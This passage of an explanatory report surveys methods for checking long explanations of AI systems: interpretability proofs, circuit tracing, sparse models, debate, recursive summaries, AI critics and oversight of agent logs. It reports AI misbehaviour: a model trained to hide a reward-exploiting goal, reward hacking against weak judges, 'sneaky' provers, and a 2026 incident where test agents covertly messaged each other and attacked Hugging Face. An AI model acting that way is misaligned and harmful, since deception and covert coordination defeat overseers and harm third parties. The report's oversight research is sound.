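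The trained network, which has 10 parameters, does nearly the same thing. ARC showed that all possible pairs of numbers *x* and *y* fall into six regions. In each region, the network's choice depends on whether *ax* − *by* is positive, where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that differ from region to region. The explanation then has three costs:

- 14 bits for the signs of all 10 weights and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size
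- 4 bits for whether *a* or *b* is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the fact that *a* and *b* agree to within 1 part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions, at 11 bits per region

The total is 40 bits, enough to store five characters of plain text. Almost no surprise is left, because these facts imply an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Storing the weights at 32 bits each would take 320 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did, though it has no exact figure for that amount.

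A reader couldn't understand the forty bits without the argument about regions, which takes about a page. That argument adds no bits in surprise accounting because it involves no coincidences, but a person still has to follow it.

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even with only 32 parameters, it has too many regions for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an explanation. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle many cases at once, and believes it more or less understands the network.

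The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so listing them would take far more bits than the weights do. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One roughly stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another stores the amount by which the most recent number exceeds it. This helped ARC build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network connect to many others, and ARC could not match them to the parts of its own design.

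Readers have made some progress on the problem. One found that a simple formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in what four of the neurons receive from the previous step. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network makes no mistakes if every number except the two largest is set to zero, so its errors come from the other eight numbers. That reader also showed that the network works quite differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Neither reader had used these findings to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, which is what ARC asks for.

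ARC usually applies an easier test than surprise accounting. Such an estimate passes if it is at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to pass this test on the 432-parameter network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC can now beat random sampling on much larger networks, but only on wide, untrained ones with random weights. ARC compares this to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, again for untrained networks.

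### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had about 8,300 parameters.

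A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it has read. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 48, then 50 gets about 12 times as much weight. The network then copies whatever dominates the average.

There are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves how accurate it is, and requires no understanding of how it works. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which use some knowledge of the mechanism to avoid part of this work. The table shows three of them, with averages over 151 trained networks.

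| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate parts of the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof uses the fact that attention takes an average, so if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. This makes the number of cases scale with 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power. The shortest proof also treats attention as depending only on a number's size. This is very nearly true, but allowing for the small error makes the guarantee much weaker.

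Understanding the networks therefore made the proofs up to 67 million times shorter, but lowered the accuracy they guaranteed by almost 30 percentage points. The networks' actual accuracy was unchanged. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can use this to grade explanations found by other methods, since a faithful explanation should lead to a short proof and a tight guarantee.

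The lengths in the table measure work done by a computer. A person reads only the argument that the calculation gives a valid guarantee, and that argument is much shorter than the list of weights. Similarly, mathematicians read a formal statement and let Lean check the proof.

The approach worked poorly when small errors combined. Suppose a calculation has 100 errors of size 1, each positive or negative. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that some of the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's weight tables separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. These networks have only one layer, and errors can combine in many more places in a language model with dozens.

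ARC, which funded the work, concluded that proofs about large networks are unrealistic. It prefers to assume that errors are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians do the same when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved it. ARC's estimates of the same networks' accuracy were much closer to the true values than the proofs' guarantees were. But such an estimate can change when someone notices an overlooked pattern, which is a serious weakness if someone has hidden a fault in the network.

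### Copying a network into a tree or a program

Engineers can also copy a network's behaviour into something easier to verify. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, which turns networks that play games or control machines into decision trees. VIPER first trains a tree to imitate the network. It then lets the tree play on its own, records the move the network would have made in each situation the tree reached, and trains a new tree on these examples. It gives the most weight to situations where a wrong move would do the most harm.

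One of the resulting trees provably never loses a simplified version of Pong. As with the hospital's tree, a program can check every branch, so nobody has to read the whole tree. But the proof applies only to the tree, so the engineers have to use it in place of the network, and it must perform well enough for that.

An exact copy would avoid this problem, but it can be enormous. A network like the ones in AlgZoo is equivalent to a tree that branches on whether each neuron's sum is negative at each step. For the 10-parameter network, the branches lead to just six regions. With 100 neurons, there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of branches, or about 10³⁰.

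If a network has learned a simple procedure, a program can be far shorter than a tree. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues described an automatic method that turned small recurrent networks into short Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, including adding binary numbers. All the tasks had short solutions, which may not be true of most of what a language model does.

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a harder case, a network that the trading firm published as a puzzle. A solver named Alex rewrote the network as a system of linear constraints that standard software can search. He merged small circuits that recurred in many layers and made similar simplifications, which cut the system from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The software still ran without finishing, so even the shortened description was too long for it, as well as for a person.

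### One answer at a time

Explanations of large language models usually cover a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that draws an "attribution graph" of how a model arrives at its next token. They train a second network, with features like those of a sparse autoencoder, to imitate parts of the model. The graph's nodes are mainly the features that are active on the prompt, and its edges show how strongly each one affects the others.

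Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a dictionary of 30 million features. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They could therefore say how changing the features would change the answer, which is good evidence that they understood this step.

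The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90% of the nodes, after which the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At 300 edges an hour, a person would need about 67 hours to read 20,000 of them.

Researchers follow the main paths and group related features by hand. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, this takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours, a useful explanation takes 12 hours on average, and one person can produce about 170 a year.

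People end up reading a hand-drawn summary of a trimmed graph of an imitation of the model. Each of these simplifications can hide something. The imitation includes uninterpretable "error" nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. It also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph may show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

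The graphs can still reveal things that are hard to learn by asking the model. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the answer while another works out the last digit. But when someone asks how it got 95, it describes the standard method of carrying the 1. This explanation is shorter and much easier to read than the graph, but it doesn't match how the model computed the answer.

### Training networks to have fewer connections

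In an ordinary "dense" network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text equally well.

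One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and attention copies that information to the end of the text. The model still did the task with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value, and failed with the circuit removed.

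Another circuit determines whether a sparse model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The prediction was right, and it also held for dense models of similar ability, which the researchers hadn't explained.

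Each of these circuits took about a day of work, and the researchers had chosen ones that looked simple. Each explanation also covers only what the circuit does for its task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task uses only 9, so the explanation doesn't cover what the other 32 do.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe what single weights do across all kinds of text. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where the removal mattered. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%.

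Under the strictest test, which used ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary dense model. However, those two models were trained on different kinds of text. For a sparse and a dense model with the same design and training text, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training helps, but most weights still have no short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

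Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Mistral Large 4 uses roughly a thousand times that many weights on a single task. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes keeping larger sparse models interpretable as a challenge.

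One way to avoid the cost is to extract sparse circuits from existing models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a table of weights with the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods to work equally well, and the replacement needed less than 1% as much data. They tested this on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one table in the largest. They replaced all the main tables only in GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019.

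### Is a partial explanation enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations or for partial ones that help with a particular task. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now prefers to start from a practical safety problem, try the simplest method that might work, and measure whether it does.

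Anthropic's work on a model with a hidden goal supports this approach. Researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit biases in the software that scored its answers. The model tended not to disclose this, but interpretability methods revealed features connected with the goal. Finding these features did not require understanding unrelated abilities, such as how the model adds numbers or writes poems.

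Gao and colleagues would like to explain everything a model does. They also suggest training a sparse copy of a large model only on important situations, such as those involving deception, which would take less compute. They accept that complete explanations may never be practical, because capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the research "a very ambitious bet".

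The case for complete explanations is strongest when a failure is rare and serious. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, testers would need about a billion trials to expect to see it once. An attribution graph of an ordinary prompt probably won't reveal it either. Researchers learn something important if they find features for a hidden goal, but when they have examined only a small fraction of the model and found nothing, the goal may be in the rest. To rule out even one kind of failure, they would need to account for every part of the model that might cause it.

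A partial explanation can also be wrong about the part it covers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the same weight can do different jobs on different inputs, so a circuit that explains one task may behave unexpectedly on another.

ARC argues that researchers who want complete explanations have spent too much time partly explaining huge models and too little fully explaining slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so anyone who hopes to understand them completely should be able to explain a 432-parameter network that does only this. The argument is persuasive for people who want complete explanations, but it doesn't apply to those who only want to find particular faults.

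The value of a partial explanation is also hard to judge. In ARC's circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, noticing the pattern of NOT gates reduced the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, even though it was most of the work of the full explanation. A small reduction in surprise may therefore not show whether researchers are close to explaining a network or making no progress.

An overseer might use a complete explanation without reading it. ARC wants an algorithm that works out from a network's weights how often the network will fail. It calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

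## Can a long explanation be checked without reading all of it?

The simplest way to check part of an explanation is to pick some of its lines at random and read those. The chance of picking at least one false line is roughly

chance = 1 − (1 − share read)^*k*

where *k* is the number of false lines. If a proof has one false line and someone reads a random 1% of the proof, the chance is 1%. With 300 false lines, it is 95%. The table shows how much of a million-line explanation a person would have to read, at the earlier rate of 300 lines an hour.

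| False lines in a million | Lines to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 3,167 |
| 10 | 259,000 | 863 |
| 100 | 29,500 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1 |

Sampling is a good way to find out whether an explanation has frequent errors throughout. Someone who reads 300 random lines and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the lines are false. But a million-line explanation could still contain nearly 10,000 false lines, and a single false line can invalidate a proof.

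These figures also hold only if readers recognise every false line they see. Code reviewers missed about two in five of the defects in a change of only 31 lines. Some faults also involve two lines that are far apart and each look correct, such as the mismatched temperature units in the hospital's software. A random 1% sample includes both lines only about once in 10,000 tries.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

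In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several other computer scientists proved that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form where one false step shows up almost everywhere. A program can then test the proof by reading a few bits at random places, and the number of bits stays the same however long the proof is. This result is called the PCP theorem, for "probabilistically checkable proof". A correct proof always passes. If the claim has no proof of the stated length, anything offered as a proof fails each test at least half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent tests is less than one in a million.

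Straight lines illustrate how this works. The line through height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2 encodes the numbers 3 and 5, and its heights at positions 1 to 1,000 form a longer list. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives a different line. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these meet at position 1, so the lists differ in the other 999 places. Comparing them at one random position will almost certainly reveal the change. PCP proofs use curves that can encode far more numbers. The program also has to test that the list follows such a curve and that the encoded numbers form a valid proof.

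This method requires a complete formal proof, and a computer must process all of it to produce the longer version. The author must finalize the text before the program chooses where to look. A person still has to read the formal statement, and would not understand the bits that the program reads.

The theorem doesn't help someone reading prose, because there is no exact rule for deciding whether one English paragraph follows from another. Someone could translate the prose into a formal proof first, but then the reader would have to trust the translation. And once there is a formal proof, a kernel can check it directly.

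### Debate between AI systems

A reader can let an opponent of the argument choose which parts to check, instead of choosing them at random. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

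One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the judge wants to know how many primes there are below 1,000 and can test one number at a time. The answer is 168, but one system, Alice, says 169. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range, and says 95 below 500 and 74 from 500 up. The judge confirms that these add up to 169. The other system, Bob, knows the upper half contains only 73 primes and challenges Alice's count of 74. Alice splits the upper half in two, Bob challenges whichever count is wrong, and after about ten rounds they reach a single number. If it is 989, which Alice counted as prime, the judge finds that 989 = 23 × 43 and Bob wins.

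The judge has checked about ten sums and one number instead of a thousand numbers. For the primes below a trillion, 40 rounds would be enough. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong count to challenge.

A debate can also connect distant parts of an explanation. Suppose Alice has written the change to the hospital's software, and Bob says it will miss a patient with a temperature of 39.5°C. Alice replies that the fever rule is correct because temperatures arrive in Fahrenheit. Bob points to the line where the form stores them in Celsius. The judge reads two lines, about a thousand lines apart, and finds a defect that ten people reviewing separate parts would have missed.

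In theory, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and three more for its output and two inputs.

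Irving and colleagues tried a small version in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the theoretical results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can expose Alice's false count of the primes only if he can work out which half is wrong.

### When nobody can find the flaw

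In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims it is prime, and argues that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. Splitting the range again doesn't help. If Bob has to guess each time, the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and Alice will win.

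Bob can present the quick test, with a proof that it works. But Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, without saying where. If the judge checks one step of Bob's proof, it will be correct, but one small step of Alice's argument will almost certainly be correct too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that Bob's silence therefore proves little. They were more worried by their trials with human debaters, in which they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. A dishonest debater keeps making claims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, until enough of them are false to support the wrong answer. The debater doesn't know which ones are false.

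Honest arguments can look just as fragile. In one that Barnes and Christiano mapped, the final step the two sides disagreed about most was one that one side considered almost certain and the other 96% likely. If an argument depends on all of 30 independent steps being true, it is 74% likely to be right when each step is 99% likely, but 29% likely when each is 96% likely. The judge would have to tell 99% from 96% to decide whom to believe.

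They concluded that people can trust a long argument only if random checks could have exposed a wrong conclusion. The argument must therefore be either short enough for someone to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. So in the hard cases, debate does no better than the sampling formula.

The AI system may also have no usable argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation can be short in the form the system uses but too long for it to write out in steps people can judge.

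### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, a result known as doubly-efficient debate. But for a large program, the debater would have to explain how and why every part works, including the parts that nobody disputes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way to avoid that problem. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim, and the process repeats until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.

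Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, so Bob's figure will be off by 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next two rounds, Bob will be off by 1 point and then 0.1. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gets almost no reward for hiding the flaw.

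The drawback is that an honest Alice can also lose if her argument is delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only when her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Suppose the question is whether most studies find that a drug works. If two-thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, one mistake is enough, so *ρ* is 50. An argument with 50 steps that all have to be true also has a *ρ* of 50.

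Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to reject delicate arguments when every step depends on imprecise human judgement. This is sensible for medical evidence, but it excludes most mathematical proofs. It also excludes the claim that no branch of the hospital's decision tree gives a patient with chest pain a low-risk score, because a single bad branch makes the claim false. A program can check every branch of a tree, but nobody has a similar program for arguments in ordinary language.

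Each extra part also multiplies the computing Bob needs by roughly eight, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Three of the coauthors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method that works for each question. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a part of the argument at random for further debate. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the ones she lists do not support it, so a random pick exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time.

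If the argument has five levels like this, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. A judge would need roughly 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the lie, which would take 256 hours at five minutes each. That is still far less work than checking the full argument, which would end in about 9.5 billion separate claims if every level had 99 parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can ask for human judgements but knows nothing about how people make them.

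### Summaries of summaries

Another way to save reading is to have a model summarise an explanation in stages. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to do this with novels. The model summarised each section of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. During training, people compared two summaries of the same passage, judging them only against the text the model had been given, which might be part of the book or a set of earlier summaries. Each comparison would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read the whole book.

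The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, and paid two people to read each one. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries. Summaries of whole books scored worse than those of single passages, because mistakes built up from one level to the next. Current models can process an entire novel at once and would do much better, but a person who hasn't read the book still needs some way to check the result.

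The intermediate summaries let a reader check a sentence in the final summary without reading the whole text. Suppose a book has 100,000 words and each of three levels of summary shortens the text tenfold, so the final summary has 100 words. A reader who doubts a sentence in it can read the summaries it came from, then the ones below those, then the original passage. They read about 1,000 words at each level, or 3,000 in all.

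Tracing can catch a false statement but not an omission, which leaves no sentence to trace. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of love or resentment spread through a book. Each may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary leaves out a main theme. Splitting the book also removes context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

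### Training a model to write checkable answers

A whole answer is easier to read if the model has learned to write clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

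The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They prompted the large model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated this for several rounds, each time training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

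People got better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model's judgements. By the end, they could check these solutions about as well as the original model's, and the answers were correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", though they measured how well people could check the solutions. They suggest that a model might avoid it by working out the answer by any method and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

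The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge, according to a pilot test that the researchers describe as possibly flawed. A company using this method would therefore also train a model to make subtle mistakes, which might be useful for testing reviewers but dangerous elsewhere. The method needed problems with known answers. It failed when the verifier was too small, and the solutions were hard to check when the verifier was as large as the prover.

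### Debates with human judges

Experiments suggest that debate somewhat helps people judge claims about a text they haven't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, and the debaters quoted passages from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters were AI models, debate did no better than a single adviser, but those models were much weaker than today's.

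*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with 507 people. The researchers ensured that about half the participants began with a mistaken view of an unfamiliar technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about it. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

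| What judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but people who judged alone were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves brought no further improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

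The way debaters argue can also sway judges regardless of who is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which style of argument alone moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

These experiments used short debates about questions with two possible answers. None required anyone to find a fault in a million-line explanation, the kind of task where debate should save the most reading. AI companies also don't seem to depend on debate yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using a protocol of this kind in production.

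### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in another system's work and reports them to a person. This is simpler than a full debate because no opponent has to respond. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested a critic on code. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as it found alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist.

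Suppose a million-line explanation contains 20 faults, and a critic reports 16 of them along with 30 false alarms. At five minutes per report, a person can check all 46 in under four hours. In the same time, they could read about 1,150 randomly chosen lines, with about a 2% chance of seeing even one fault. These numbers are invented, but they show why a mediocre critic can be far more useful than random sampling. The four faults the critic missed would remain, and the person would have no reason to look for them.

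A survey at the AAAI-26 conference suggests that AI critics and people miss different things. The organisers gave reviewers AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the committee members who responded thought the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% thought it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions, and nobody knew how many faults the papers contained.

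AI help may also be weakest where people need it most. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system that checks facts itself when it is confident and leaves the other cases to people. On those cases, the AI assistant was less accurate than the people it was assisting.

Length can be a problem even in a critic's reports. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. But when critics had no word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which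 sometimes left too little room to explain a real mistake.

### What people read and whom they trust

All these methods replace some of the reading with trust, usually in another machine.

| Method | What a person reads | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A random share of the lines | Any serious fault affects many lines |
| PCP theorem | The formal statement | The program that runs the tests |
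| Debate | The disputed branch of the argument | The opponent can find a flaw and will point to it |
| Prover-estimator debate | One small claim at the end | The estimator has learned to give good probabilities |
| Summaries of summaries | One passage or group of summaries | The model left out nothing important lower down |
| Prover-verifier training | The whole answer | Answers that a small model can check are easy for people too |
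| AI critic | The faults it reports | The critic missed nothing serious |

Two copies of one model used as debaters may also miss the same errors. A critic model from another company might catch more of them, but it could still miss some if it was trained on similar data.

The hospital could test a critic with planted faults, just as a company can test its human reviewers. If the critic finds 95 out of 100, it will probably find most other faults of the same kinds. The test is less useful for obfuscated arguments, because engineers know where they planted a fault, while even the system that produced an obfuscated argument may be unable to locate the mistake in it.

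## What do overseers of AI systems have to read today?

People who oversee AI systems mostly read records of what a system did and wrote, because nobody can learn much from reading its weights. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

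The main records are logs and written reasoning. A log lists every command an AI agent ran and every result it got back. A model works through a problem in its written reasoning, or chain of thought, before it acts. Developers also publish safety reports for outsiders, based on records like these and on tests.

Reports on AI systems are long, but a person can read them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, sets out the model's test results in about 240 pages. Reading it takes 12 hours at three minutes a page. The logs and reasoning behind such reports can take decades to read.

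### The records of one incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked through the records.

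The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, though OpenAI redacted some of the exact figures. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' message board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and after piecing these together they counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

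The table estimates how long one person would need to read everything once. It assumes two million tokens per transcript, which may be too low, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. It allows 20 seconds for each message and three minutes for each page. Fortune (2026) gives the page counts for METR's report and for OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Text | Size | Hours to read once |
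|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | about 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Message board, without the files | about 63,000 messages | 350 |
| AI-written analysis of the records | over 1,000 pages | over 50 |
| METR's report | 91 pages | 5 |
| OpenAI's report | 37 pages | 2 |

Reading the transcripts alone would take 65 working years at the speed of reading a novel, without checking anything. The messages would probably take longer than the table suggests, because agents posted them as folder names, in capital letters and heavy shorthand. In one message, an agent asks another to find a way to "BIND_FORGE_TO_XML_EFFECT". The investigators can read every word of it but don't know what it means.

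### How the investigators got through them

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They ran twelve "sweeps" of the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. In each sweep, the model read every transcript in pieces short enough to process at once. It listed the most relevant entries in each piece, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up the context and wrote an analysis.

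The three investigators read many of the messages themselves, as well as passages from many of the transcripts. An AI agent usually picked the passages, but the investigators also chose some at random.

By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could go through all the transcripts in under seven minutes, if they are the length assumed in the table. In total, the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

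The AI agents' analysis gave the investigators more to read, and it was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For two of the twelve sweeps, on large joint projects and on how agents organised teams, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of it. For a third, on evading security checks, they relied on examples from an earlier run on fewer transcripts. METR acknowledges that the investigators had to defer substantially to the AI agents.

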